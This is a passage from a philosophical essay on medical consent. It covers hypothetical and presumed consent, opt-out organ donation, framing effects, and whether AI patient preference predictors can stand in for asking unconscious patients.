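Some philosophers combine the two views. Renzo points out that the person receiving consent also needs a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. He therefore holds that full consent requires one person to have an attitude and the other to be sensitive to it. If only the attitude is present, the consent is defective, and the other person may owe an apology or an explanation. Keiser argues in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022) that attitudes and behavior can each create permissions, in different ways and contexts, so consent is not a single thing.

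### A private decision and no decision

Tomas, another invented patient, saw a film last year about people who live at home on ventilators. He decided that he would want the same and told nobody. He is now unconscious. Nobody ever asked him or Ines, and his doctors face the same decision as Ines's doctors.

On the behavioral view, neither has consented. On the mental-state view, Tomas might have, but having a preference is not enough. Tomas may only have planned to say yes if a doctor asked, and someone who plans to sell her house has not sold it. Hurd would require him to have intended that doctors ventilate him, while Alexander would require him to have waived his objection. Alexander adds that consent depends on what the person knows about the act, and Tomas may have learned too little from one film. If he did waive his objection, Renzo would presumably call his consent defective, since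 doctors cannot respond to a decision they don't know about.

Ines had no intention, waiver or decision about ventilators, so she consented only if a much weaker attitude is enough. Keiser offers a simplified model in which a person mentally consents to whatever she is not opposed to, including things that leave her indifferent. By that standard Ines consented to ventilation, because she had never considered it and so was not opposed to it. For the same reason, she consented to going without it and to every treatment she had never heard of. Keiser does not propose the model as a serious definition, and also requires that consent be about the act in question. An absence of opposition isn't about anything. So a plausible mental-state view requires some attitude toward the treatment, and people who construct their preferences when asked may have no such attitude until then.

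### Standing, tacit, presumed and hypothetical consent

Standing consent is permission given once for many later occasions. A woman tells her neighbor that he may come in and water her plants whenever she is away, and he need not ask again next summer. Standing consent can cover things the person has no preference about. A patient who tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best has permitted treatments she has never thought about, although such broad permission may not be informed enough for major surgery. An advance directive can also give standing consent.

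Tacit consent is consent that a person gives by staying silent, or by other behavior that everyone understands as agreement. In an example from A. John Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the chairman of a board announces that the next meeting will be on a different day, asks for objections and hears none. This can count as consent even on the behavioral view. *Permissive consent*, which argues against the mental-state view, holds that people can consent through many kinds of behavior besides speech. Simmons requires that the board members know their silence will count as agreement, so a member who had fallen asleep did not consent. They must also have enough time and an easy way to object, and the consequences of objecting must not be too bad for them.

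Presumed consent is a policy for how to act when one doesn't know whether someone agrees. A wedding photographer, for example, takes pictures of guests on the assumption that they don't mind. The assumption may be true or false for each guest, and the photographer finds out only if someone complains.

An emergency doctor who treats an unconscious stranger relies on hypothetical consent, which can also apply to someone who is awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines a man about to cross a dangerously unstable bridge. A bystander who shares no language with him, and so cannot warn him in time, holds him back. The man has not consented and is trying to get away, but he would have consented if he had known the bridge was unstable.

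The condition may also be simply that somebody asks, in which case a forecaster can try to predict the answer. Stubbs, writing about sex, proposes that a person reasonably believes someone consents if he is justified in believing she would say yes if he asked there and then. Enoch borrows an example from Japa Pallikkathayil in which such a yes is not enough for permission. A colleague would gladly lend his book to anyone who asked, but would resent someone taking it without asking. Even if a forecaster were certain he would say yes, taking the book without asking would still wrong him.

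### Is hypothetical consent worth anything?

John Rawls argued that principles of justice are fair if people would agree to them without knowing their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin (1975) replied in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does not quench anyone's thirst. If consent is a power, it changes nothing unless a person uses it, even if she would have used it.

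Enoch also sets out a subtler objection. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to live and would have consented to it for reasons such as her fear of death or her love for her family. Those seem to be good reasons to give her the transfusion whether or not she would have consented. Her hypothetical consent then merely follows from those reasons and adds nothing to the case for the transfusion.

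He replies with an analogy to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and if all of them would have the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of love of life, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in every case where she would have agreed, then her particular reason doesn't matter, only that she would have agreed. Her reasons for agreeing also need not be the doctor's reason for giving the transfusion, which may be that she would have consented.

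Enoch's main evidence is a comparison of unconscious patients who need blood. One would have welcomed it, and another would have refused it because of her religion. Survival would be equally good for both, and neither has said anything, but there seems to be some moral difference between treating one and treating the other. A third would have refused only because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks treating this patient is permissible because he sees his fear as something to overcome and not as part of who he is, whereas treating the religious patient against her deep commitments would be an assault on her self.

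Enoch distinguishes two concerns behind respect for autonomy. Non-alienation is the concern that a person's life should fit her deepest commitments. Sovereignty is the concern that certain decisions should be hers to make. If Enoch's daughter refuses to pass him the salt for the sake of his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she overrides him on a matter that is his to decide. He thinks hypothetical consent can satisfy non-alienation but never sovereignty. This explains why a prediction of what a patient would choose can help when she is unconscious and cannot decide, but cannot replace her decision when she is conscious. It also explains why no hypothetical consent makes sex permissible after a refusal.

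The two concerns can conflict with what a person would say. Enoch imagines a deeply religious patient who would have given in and asked for blood when he faced death. Treating him would follow his hypothetical consent but go against his commitments, and Enoch isn't sure what to do. Ines's case is different because her values leave the question of ventilation open, so neither choice would clearly alienate her from them. Even if Enoch is right, her hypothetical consent gives her doctors little guidance.

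### Reasons for respecting choices nobody made

Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, are more skeptical. They ask whether the usual reasons for letting people make their own decisions also support following the decision a patient would have made.

People often enjoy deciding for themselves and dislike having things forced on them. An unconscious patient feels neither, and a confused one is more likely to care about what she wants now than about what she would want if she were competent. If either recovers, she may be glad that her surrogate chose as she would have, but she won't have the satisfaction of having chosen. Making decisions also helps children learn to make them, but a surrogate's correct guess won't restore that ability to a patient with advanced dementia.

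A better reason to imagine what the patient would have decided is that people usually know their own interests best. But this supports relying on the best available judge, and the patient is not currently competent to judge. Her surrogate has to work out what she would have decided, and he may be no better at that than at working out directly what would be good for her. Broström and Johansson accept that imagining her decision might still be the most reliable method, but that would need separate evidence.

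Some people value being responsible for their own lives. But a person doesn't become responsible for a decision just because she would have made it. If a surrogate makes the decision for her, he remains responsible for it.

Deciding for oneself may also be good in itself. Writers on medical ethics often describe substituted judgment as a weaker form of this good. Broström and Johansson answer that a small change can destroy a value altogether, as when someone sings almost in tune. They add that if a doctor did what a competent patient would have chosen but did not ask her, we would call it paternalism, which most people consider the opposite of respect for her autonomy, not a slightly weaker form of it.

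The last reason on Broström and Johansson's list is Stephen Darwall's view that competent people have the authority to demand respect for their choices, whether or not this benefits them, but an unconscious patient makes no demands. They claim that people who defend substituted judgment as a form of self-determination have yet to supply an argument that bridges the gap, but they do not claim to have proved that no argument could.

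They suggest two other ways to justify asking what the patient would have chosen. When a family chooses a hymn for a funeral because the dead man would have liked it, they honor him rather than obey him, and surrogates may do something similar. Like Andersson and Johansson, they also think the question may stop surrogates from imposing their own values. On either justification, avoiding a decision the patient would never have made may matter more than finding the exact one she would have made. A transfusion for Judith would fail that test, while both options for Ines would pass it.

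Broström and Johansson disagree with Enoch less than they appear to. They set aside theories on which autonomy is about a person's deepest values, and Enoch's non-alienation is a theory of that kind. Their self-determination is close to what he calls sovereignty, and he too thinks hypothetical consent cannot satisfy it.

### Silence on the organ donor register

Some countries treat people as having consented to organ donation without asking them. Under these opt-out systems, people count as willing unless they have recorded an objection, whereas opt-in systems require them to sign up. Since England switched to opt-out in May 2020, its law has deemed most adults to have consented to donation after death, with exceptions for recent arrivals and for people who had lacked the capacity to understand the system for a significant period. Deemed consent does not apply if relatives or close friends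 provide information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the deceased would not have consented, but nobody has to show that the deceased would have said yes.

In the Netherlands, which switched the same year, the government writes to every adult, sends a reminder to those who don't answer, and then registers them as having no objection. This comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. But the entry is the same for a woman who read the letters and was happy to do nothing, and so may have consented tacitly, as for a man who never opened them and so did not. "No objection" is accurate for both only in the sense that neither recorded one.

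Silence is also weak evidence of what people think, because few unwilling people formally object. Suppose 80 of 100 people would agree to donate if asked. If half of the unwilling 20 register an objection, 90 people stay silent and 89% of them are willing. If only two register, 98 stay silent and 82% of them are willing, so we learn almost nothing about a person from her silence. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that 99.98% of Austrians counted as consenting under opt-out, compared with 12% of people in neighbouring Germany under opt-in. The two countries' attitudes to donation probably didn't differ nearly that much.

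Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people, who imagined moving to a new state and confirming or changing their donor status. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to be one. When the default was to be a donor, 82% remained one. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79% said yes. The reasoning used earlier for the ticked boxes on advance directives suggests that about 42% would be donors under either default, 18% under neither, and the other 40% would go along with whichever default they were given. Nearly all of this last group would probably say yes if they had to choose, since 79% of people did when there was no default.

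The three groups were small and their choice was imaginary, which weakens the conclusion a supporter of opt-out could draw from them, that most silent people were willing all along and had just not gotten around to saying so. Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth (2014), in *Don't Take 'No' for an Answer*, studied real registrations and found that requiring a yes or no produced no more donors than letting people opt in, and possibly fewer. Requiring a choice is also just one way of asking, so the answers aren't necessarily the preferences people had before.

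Defaults also seem to affect what donation means to people. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein (2006) found that people take a donor default as a sign that policymakers think they ought to donate. In *The Meaning of Default Options for Potential Organ Donors* (2012), Shai Davidai, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross found that people see becoming a donor as a more substantial act under opt-in than under opt-out. Someone who stays silent under opt-out may therefore be accepting something that seems minor to her, when she would have thought much harder about signing up under opt-in. If so, her silence doesn't express the same consent that signing up would have.

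Countries that switched to opt-out have not seen the gains the experiment might suggest. Johnson and Goldstein compared actual donations across countries and estimated that opt-out was associated with about 16% more donors. Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found 20.3 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 15.4 under opt-in, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret because the countries differ in many other ways. Mirta Dallacker and colleagues (2024) instead followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after they switched, and found that the change did not increase donation from deceased donors. Results within Britain are mixed. Families in Wales agreed to donation more often in the years after it switched in 2015, and Susanna Madden and colleagues (2020) found that they became more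 likely to agree than families in England. After England switched, the share of families who agreed there fell from about 68% to about 61% within a few years, though the pandemic makes this hard to attribute to the law.

Changing the law does so little partly because doctors and nurses in most of these countries still talk to the family, and rarely go ahead if the family objects. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in England, families agree in about nine cases out of ten when the deceased had signed up to donate, but in only about half when the law deems consent. Families seem to treat silence as poor evidence of what the person wanted. In experiments by Yiling Lin, Magda Osman and colleagues (2018), people judging a dead person's true wishes also thought registration under an opt-out system showed a weaker wish to donate than registration under opt-in. Spain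 has had an opt-out law since 1979 and has very high donation rates, but John Fabre, Paul Murphy and Rafael Matesanz (2010) point out that it keeps no register of objectors and always asks the family. Matesanz, who led the Spanish system, credits the high rates to its organization, not to presumed consent.

Opt-out laws may still be justified by the lives they might save, but it is misleading to say that they reveal existing consent. Some people who stayed silent may have tacitly consented, or been privately willing in a way that the mental-state view could count as consent. Others had no attitude, and nobody may have considered the question until their family described what they would have said.

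### Which views leave something to predict

The accounts differ most over people like Tomas, who decided privately. The table omits standing and tacit consent, which on any of these accounts can exist before a doctor asks about a particular treatment.

| What consent requires | Someone who decided privately | Someone who would form a view only when asked |
|---|---|---|
| An intention or waiver (Hurd, Alexander) | Consented, if she did more than plan to say yes | Did not consent |
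| Not being opposed (Keiser's simplified model) | Consented | Consented, both to the treatment and to going without it |
| An attitude to which the other person is sensitive (Renzo) | Consented defectively | Did not consent |
| Communication when the stakes are high (Dougherty) | Did not consent | Did not consent |

A person can therefore have consented before anyone asks only if the mental-state view is right and she has already made a decision about the treatment. A pre-existing preference makes such a decision more likely, but it isn't itself a decision. On the behavioral view, whether she constructs her preferences when asked doesn't affect whether she has consented, because even a lifelong preference is not consent until she expresses it.

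A predictor's output therefore means different things on different accounts of consent. If Tomas waived his objection and the mental-state view is right, a program's estimate of an 80% chance that he consented is about whether something happened last year, and his diary could confirm that it did. Ines had made no decision that a diary could record, so the same estimate for her could only be about a conversation that never took place.

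## If asking shapes the answer, why is a real yes better than a predicted one?

Suppose the stroke had left Ines awake and able to decide for herself. She still needs long-term ventilation to survive, and a program predicts an 80% chance that she will agree if her doctor talks about survival. He could rely on that prediction, or he could ask her. Almost everyone thinks he must ask, but it is harder to explain why if his words help produce her answer.

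If a patient has no preference until a doctor asks, her yes depends partly on which doctor happened to come, and it looks as arbitrary as a predicted one. The problem extends to ordinary consent, because hospitals rely every day on agreements that patients might not have given if someone had described the same operation differently.

### An agreement that depends on the wording

Philosophers usually discuss a simpler case, in which a patient agrees to an operation when her doctor says that 90% of patients survive it but would have refused if he had said that 10% die. In *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, Hanna (2011) concludes that her consent is invalid and, more tentatively, that consent has no moral force of its own. He reasons that both descriptions are true and relevant to her decision. Her agreement under one suggests that she has waived her right not to have the operation,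 while her disposition to refuse under the other suggests that she has kept it. Hanna finds it hard to believe that the phrasing of a question could settle whether an operation is permissible.

His paradox gives a disposition to refuse the same weight as an agreement, but the patient has agreed and has not refused. Shlomo Cohen (2013), who thinks doctors may sometimes use framing to benefit their patients, makes this point when he notes that hypothetical consent is not real consent. The same principle removes part of the difficulty about Ines. If a refusal she would have given doesn't count as a refusal, a yes she would have given doesn't count as a yes either. Someone who defends a framed agreement in this way cannot also accept a prediction that the patient would agree as a substitute for asking her.

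Luke Gelinas, in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, also denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice is enough to invalidate consent. Samuel Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, adds that people agree to things for trivial reasons all the time. They sleep with someone partly because of how that person smells, or accept an invitation because they are in a good mood, and nobody thinks this voids their consent. In his example, a waiter refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have ordered the steak special if he had mentioned that instead, which is obviously ridiculous.

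But the customer did not know about the steak, so her case is one of ignorance rather than framing. A surgeon who mentioned surgery but not radiation could not defend himself by comparing himself to the waiter. Restaurants can disregard a kind of ignorance that hospitals cannot, so the example does not show that hospitals can disregard framing.

### Repairing a framed yes

Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, takes a position between Hanna's and Cohen's by comparing framing with ignorance. A man can validly agree to buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are badly hurt. Medical consent requires more knowledge because the stakes are usually higher and doctors know far more than patients can easily find out. In Chwang's view, both reasons also apply to framing. A patient decides less autonomously if she lacks the relevant facts or cannot reason consistently about the ones she has.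 So wherever consent must be informed, it must also be free of important framing effects.

He rejects three ways of achieving this. A doctor could argue that the patient would still have agreed if she had been immune to framing, but the doctor cannot check this and needs her actual agreement anyway. The doctor could give her both figures, as Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp recommend, but she may cling to whichever she heard first. The doctor could also avoid words that suggest gain or loss and show her a pie chart, but if red catches her eye more than blue, she may agree when survival is red and refuse when death is red, and neither chart is neutral.

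Chwang's solution is debiasing, which means removing the framing effect so that the patient would give the same answer however the doctor described the facts. A doctor might explain what framing does and why the descriptions are equivalent. He might also have the patient write down the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which eliminated framing effects on medical decisions in a study by Sammy Almashat and colleagues (2008). Director doubts that debiasing will work, and cites Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's conclusion that there is little evidence that educating people about their biases rids them of them. The study and Blumenthal-Barby's conclusion could both be right, because listing advantages and disadvantages is different from being taught about bias. If query theory is correct, the list works by making the patient recall both sides.

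Chwang's standard would be demanding for patients like Ines. Suppose 100 of them each have a fixed answer to each wording, with 80 saying yes when the doctor talks about survival and 40 saying yes when he talks about death. At least 20 must say yes to both, since 80 and 40 add up to 20 more than 100, and at most 40 can. So between a quarter and a half of the 80 who agree when they hear about survival would also have agreed if they had heard about death. A yes from a patient who hears about death is better evidence that the patient would agree under either wording, because at least half of those 40, and possibly all of them, would also have agreed if they had heard about survival.

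Chwang considers the objection that different ways of debiasing might lead to different answers. A patient might agree under every description if told to think like a scientist, but refuse under every one if told to think like an insurance agent. He replies that nobody has shown this happens, and that a doctor could warn patients about this effect too. This reply is probably good enough for most patients, but it is less convincing for someone whose reasons are as evenly balanced as Ines's, because a small push could decide the matter at any stage.

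He worries that pie charts and paired figures may fail to bring out what the patient "genuinely" prefers. But Ines may have no genuine preference about ventilators for the wrong chart to hide. Debiasing could still help her weigh everything, reach a decision and stand by it however the options were described. But then the weighing would have produced her preference, so it would matter who did the weighing.

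### Working out what one wants

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people do not normally learn their own attitudes by observing themselves. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky. She answers a question about her mind by answering one about the weather, which Moran calls transparency. She could instead infer from the umbrella in her hand that she expects rain, as a stranger would. But if she could learn of her belief only in that way, and considering the weather did nothing to change it, she would be alienated from it. Moran thinks people can speak for their own attitudes because it is up to them to make up their minds.

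Suppose Ines's doctor shows her the program's forecast and she replies, "Then I suppose I want it." She would be treating her own wishes as facts about somebody else. She can learn from the 80% what she is likely to say, but she still has to decide whether to live on a ventilator. The figure is only indirectly relevant to that decision, perhaps as evidence that people like her found something worthwhile in such a life. So even a perfectly accurate forecast, though useful to her doctor, cannot make the decision for her.

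Moran's account fits beliefs better than desires. People don't become thirsty by deliberating, and a smoker can decide that he has every reason to quit and still want a cigarette. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that attempts by Moran and others to extend transparency to desires either fail to explain why people have special authority about what they want or rely on something other than looking outward. Corbi (2007) objects that Moran separates deciding from observing oneself too sharply, and that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between the two takes place within deliberation.

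Corbí's point applies to Ines. While she is deciding, she may notice that she feels sick with dread whenever she pictures the machine and count that as a reason against it. Shimamura's point matters less here, because consent does not depend on a craving. The doctor needs her verdict on whether to go ahead, and a verdict is much more like a belief than like thirst. If she agrees to ventilation while dreading it, she has still made up her mind.

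### Committing to one of two options

However, Ines may deliberate for a week without finding that either her independence or her time with her family counts for more. She might then be indifferent, meaning that she sees the two options as exactly as good as each other. If so, any small improvement to one option should make her prefer it. Suppose the hospital offers her a slightly quieter ventilator. If she is just as torn as before, she was not indifferent.

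The philosopher Ruth Chang says that options like these are on a par. Neither is better, and they are not equally good, but they can still be compared. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013), she argues that a person can create new reasons by committing herself. Her main example is love. She thinks that committing to a partner is itself the source of some of the reasons one has to look after him. On the usual view, a commitment only triggers a reason that was already there, as a promise does under the general rule that people should keep their promises. When options are on a par, a person can put herself behind a feature of one of them, and may then have most reason to choose it. She cannot do this with just any option, because her other reasons limit which options are on a par.

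If Ines commits herself to seeing her niece grow up, she gains a reason for ventilation that she did not have before. A forecaster might have known that she would probably do this. But the reason does not exist until she does, so a doctor who ventilated her based on the forecast could not appeal to it. Asking her therefore matters even if the forecast is accurate.

Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, applies Chang's work to medicine. She thinks many patients facing serious decisions have incomplete preferences, and that they exercise what she calls "formative autonomy" when they settle for themselves how to weigh their values against one another. A nudge may deprive people of a chance to do this. That hardly matters when a breakfast menu steers them toward oatmeal, but it does when the choice will affect what kind of life they have, as in decisions about continuing a pregnancy or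 stopping chemotherapy.

Both accounts have the same gap. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, acknowledges that a capacity to create reasons by willing seems mysterious. Raskoff, in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, a short version of her argument, admits that she does not know how a person can settle an incomplete preference rationally. If nothing in Ines's values favors ventilation, a skeptic will say that her commitment is an arbitrary choice accompanied by feeling. This objection is weaker against Raskoff's claim than against Chang's. Even if Ines's decision is partly arbitrary, it may matter that she made it, since it will shape her own life.

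Neither account shows that anyone else has to ask. A person can make the kind of commitment Chang describes without telling anybody. Tomas may have made one after watching his film. People often make such commitments when a doctor asks, and the question helps those who would otherwise put the matter off.

### Ines says yes

The doctor goes to Ines's bedside and talks about survival. Ines asks whether she could live at home and whether she could stop later. She thinks about it overnight and says yes.

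The doctor now has her permission, which he lacked the day before on both the behavioral and the mental-state views of consent, whatever the program predicted. She may also have a preference she lacked before and, if Chang is right, a new reason. She can hold the doctor to what he told her, and if she regrets the decision next month, she will regret something she did.

Her yes does not change the facts about ventilators or the chance that she will adapt to one. It neither proves nor refutes the forecast, since an 80% chance of a yes is compatible with either answer. It also does not show that she wanted ventilation all along, or that she would have said yes to the other doctor. On the figures above, the chance that she would have is still no better than even.

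A conversation also has more possible outcomes than a yes/no forecast. She might have refused to discuss it until her brother arrived, asked the doctor to decide, or agreed on a condition. Suppose that of 100 people like her, 80 would say yes to a plain question, but 30 of those 80 would agree only to a three-month trial if they could bargain. A doctor who ventilates all 100 indefinitely would be right 80% of the time by the program's standard, but only 50 would get treatment on terms they would have chosen.

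A better program could also forecast the conditions, and perhaps even the questions people would ask. It would make fewer mistakes, but it would not give Ines a say in the terms. A competent patient can reasonably want a say even if the program would have guessed the terms correctly.

### Invented reasons, quick answers and steering

People are often wrong about why they chose something. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants confidently explained their preference for faces they had rejected. Ines may say she agreed for her niece's sake when the doctor's calm voice influenced her more. This would be a serious problem if the value of asking depended on her explaining her choice accurately.

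The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues in her "agency model" that people's authority over their own minds comes from their capacity to shape their states of mind, not from a talent for describing them. When Ines says that she wants to live for her niece, she is partly taking on a task. She can arrange the visits, put up with the machine for their sake, and so make what she said true. McGeer adds that we owe people deference about themselves to the extent that we treat them as rational, responsible agents.

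This answers only part of the objection. Ines has no special authority about what caused her to say yes an hour ago. The participants in the experiments also made their words true in a small way, since they came to prefer the faces they had been tricked into defending. So a person's power to make her words true is worth much less if someone has misled her about what she chose or what she was choosing between.

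Many patients also answer without deliberating. Epstein and Peters note that seriously ill patients may say yes when asked whether they "want everything done," even when "everything" might be undesirable. Raskoff, following Chang, says that people drift when they take an option because it is the path of least resistance, without settling on it. They may later prefer it because they are used to it. She thinks this can be worse, because something outside them has then settled their preference.

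Moran and Chang don't defend a yes like that. It may even be a worse guide to the patient's values than a forecast based on what she said when she had time to think. But she had the chance to refuse, which a forecast would not have given her. Director argues that competent adults may be inconsistent and irrational without losing the right to be left alone. That seems correct, but the right protects a hasty refusal better than it supports a hasty yes, because a doctor needs permission to put a tube in her windpipe but not to leave her alone. However, a doctor who keeps questioning a hasty yes may delay treatment she needs to stay alive.

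The hardest objection to answer is that the doctor influences the patient's decision. In one of Raskoff's examples, a student is torn between medicine and philosophy. Her adviser signs her up for pre-med courses, hands her leaflets about medical schools and tells her she is free to cancel. If she chooses to become a doctor, he will have made much of that choice for her.

Director replies that doctors cannot avoid influencing patients, since they have to describe the options somehow. If two descriptions are equally manipulative, he says, manipulation gives no reason to pick one over the other, and the doctor should use the one that leads the patient toward what she herself wants. This works for a patient who plainly wants to live and would be scared off a safe operation by the word "mortality." Ines's wants do not favor either option, so Director's rule does not tell her doctor which description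 to use.

Moti Gorin and colleagues drew a different conclusion from Halpern's experiment with pre-ticked boxes on advance directives. They argued that clinicians may steer patients who have no authentic preference toward what is in their best interests, because there is no such preference to override. Raskoff replies that these patients still have to settle what they want, so doctors have more reason to be careful with them. She does not claim that this always outweighs the benefit of steering. She also thinks people infer too much from the fact that doctors cannot avoid influencing patients, since a doctor can use that influence to get a patient to stop and weigh her values rather than just to get a yes.

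In practice the two are hard to tell apart. When Ines's doctor mentions her niece, he may be reminding her of something she cares about or choosing the one consideration that will win her over, and he may not know which. Epstein and Peters ask how a physician could tell good construction from bad, and say neither standard model of patient care fully answers this. The more a patient's yes results from her doctor's steering, the less it adds to a prediction of how patients respond to that steering.

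### Causing an answer and making it hers

All these objections concern what causes Ines's answer, and the experiments on wording show only that questions are among the causes. A film or a friend's death could also make her want ventilation. In principle, a drug could make anyone who took it agree to ventilation and sincerely want it. A doctor who slipped it into her tea could predict her yes with certainty, and she would mean it, but hardly anyone would say that she had decided.

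The drug produces her answer whatever she thinks of the reasons, whereas the question gives her something to think about. Even if the question is badly worded, she can still ask what the other figure is. So her answer can be her own even though asking caused it. Asking threatens this only to the extent that it works like the drug.

A further claim is that asking someone is part of what makes the answer her own, just as a registrar's question is part of a wedding. The question prompts the bride to say "I do" and is also part of the ceremony in which those words marry her, whereas a friend's correct prediction of the words would not marry her.

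Medical consent is only partly like this. A patient can request a vaccination before anyone has asked her about it. Moran's deliberation and Chang's commitment require her to answer the question for herself, but they don't require someone else to raise it. If Ines had raised it herself, her decision would have been just as much hers.

The exception is an agreement on terms. If Ines says she will accept the ventilator for three months and then wants to talk again, and her doctor promises to come back and ask, he has done more than cause her answer. His promise is part of what she agreed to, so neither of them could have made the agreement alone.

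## What should doctors and AI systems do if answers form in the asking?

If Ines were awake, her doctor could talk with her until she reached a decision. While she is unconscious, other people have to decide for her. Proposals for how they should do that differ mainly in how much of a preference they assume she had before the stroke.

### Deciding for Ines while she is unconscious

The personalized predictor assumes the most. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, developers could train it on a patient's emails, medical records, waiting-room questionnaires, and choices in a phone game that required trade-offs between values. Relatives could fill some gaps by answering questions about her. The program would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how certain she was about both.

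Patients' preferences about how others should decide for them may be no more settled than their preferences about treatment. The proposal cites evidence that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

Certainty is the most useful of the three forecasts for Ines, but a single percentage would be hard to interpret. A 60% chance of yes could mean that she had a firm view that is hard to infer from her emails, or that her answer would have depended on how the doctor asked. A program could separate these cases by giving one forecast for each way of asking, such as 80% and 40% for Ines and 2% and 1% for Judith. To train it, researchers would need answers to several wordings of each question.

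Beatrice Marchegiani, in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against using AI to predict patients' preferences at all. If a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her family can read them. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general text it was first trained on, and the family cannot tell when this happens. In Marchegiani's example, a car crash leaves Alice unconscious and brain-damaged, and she would be paralyzed if she survived. A month earlier, she had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. A model trained on her messages might predict that she would refuse life support, but the prediction would leave out the date, the friend and the long discussion around the remark. If Alice had for years repeated her church's opposition to withdrawing life support and only recently confided her doubts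 to a friend, the model would probably reproduce the older view, because it appears more often.

Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" that would find relevant passages in a patient's messages without generating any text. It would convert each passage and the clinician's question into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and return the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The family and doctors would see the patient's own words, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. This exposes more of the private lives of the patient and her friends than a forecast does, so Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the passages first.

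The retriever would find nothing from Ines about ventilators, and a blank result would be less misleading than a confident sentence in her style. But it might well return a message about how much she likes living alone and another about her niece. The sample output in Marchegiani's article includes general remarks, such as one about the importance of the patient's faith. Ines's brother would be constructing a preference for her from remarks like these, and the layout of the screen could influence him as a doctor's wording would have influenced her. If query theory is right, reading the messages about independence first will make him think of more reasons against the ventilator. Showing the two lists to two relatives in opposite orders would be a simple precaution.

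Even a clear statement is prompted by something. Alice made her remark while discussing a right-to-die case in the news with a friend, and she might have said something different in response to a story about an unexpected recovery. The retriever at least shows the family that context.

Marchegiani's argument doesn't cover patients with plenty of evidence that is all indirect. A man may have made a hundred remarks that bear on the decision, none decisive, but ninety leaning the same way. A model might add them up where a relative reading six excerpts could not. Nobody has shown that a model would do this reliably, but the possibility is a reason to keep working on predictors for people like him. Such a predictor wouldn't help with Ines, because her remarks would not lean either way.

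### Following the life she valued

Both tools look for the answer the patient would have given. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, think surrogates should instead choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself. On their view, asking what she would have decided is only a rule of thumb, useful because people usually decide according to their values. Even if the way options were framed often swayed her, her surrogate has no reason to choose as the framing would have led her to.

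Like Enoch, they would respect a religious objection to injections but not a fear of needles that the patient herself regretted. They also describe a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, got angry with them and ignored their interests, then later apologized. A predictor trained on his past decisions would probably learn to ignore his family's interests too, whereas a surrogate guided by the life he valued would take his apologies into account.

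This approach suits people who form preferences when asked, because it requires only that they had values. Phillips and Wendler accept that several options may fit those values equally well, as when someone chooses among five favorite restaurants, and that the surrogate may then have no correct choice to find. Ines's brother could stop searching for one, which might spare him some guilt, but he still has to make a choice that matters far more than where to eat.

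Doctors in his position usually decide according to the patient's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictors could make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster, even if critics are right that data about other people should not be used to determine what a patient would have chosen. Such decisions are common in intensive care, so the benefit could be large.

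The most useful forecast for Ines would be about her life on a ventilator, rather than how she would answer a question about it. It would estimate how many people with similar strokes leave the hospital and how they rate their lives a year later. This doesn't require her to have had a preference. But only survivors can rate their lives, and a survey's wording can affect ratings as well as choices. A program could apply the same skewed ratings to every patient, so its forecasts could be consistent and still be wrong.

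*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. It attributes this to developers treating predictors as copies of advance directives, which give the same few answers regardless of the setting, the timing or who is involved. Its example is intensive care after severe brain injury, where the decision may come up several times as the outlook becomes clearer.

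That suggests another option for Ines, a time-limited trial, in which doctors and family agree to try a treatment for a set period and then decide whether to continue (Quill and Holloway 2011). If Ines has a real chance of waking up able to decide, a trial of ventilation keeps open the chance to ask her. But she might spend weeks in a condition she would have refused, and once the machine is running, continuing becomes the default, which her family may find hard to reverse. So the case for a trial depends on how likely she is to wake, which doctors can estimate better than her answer.

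### Helping someone reach a decision

When patients can talk, Epstein and Peters want physicians to ask themselves whether they have framed the options in more than one way and how their own feelings may have influenced the patient. They also suggest introducing doubt to test how firm a preference is. A doctor might say that a 10% risk seems large to some people and small to others compared with the benefit. This may make the patient more anxious and conflicted, but Epstein and Peters don't see that as a sign that the decision is going badly.

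Some of their suggestions leave the patient freer than others. The remark about risk gives her two ways to see a number. They also suggest telling a patient who dreads a colostomy (an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen) that most people who have one report a high quality of life. This is true and corrects a common mistake, but it also pushes her toward the operation. Epstein and Peters present all of these suggestions as still to be tested.

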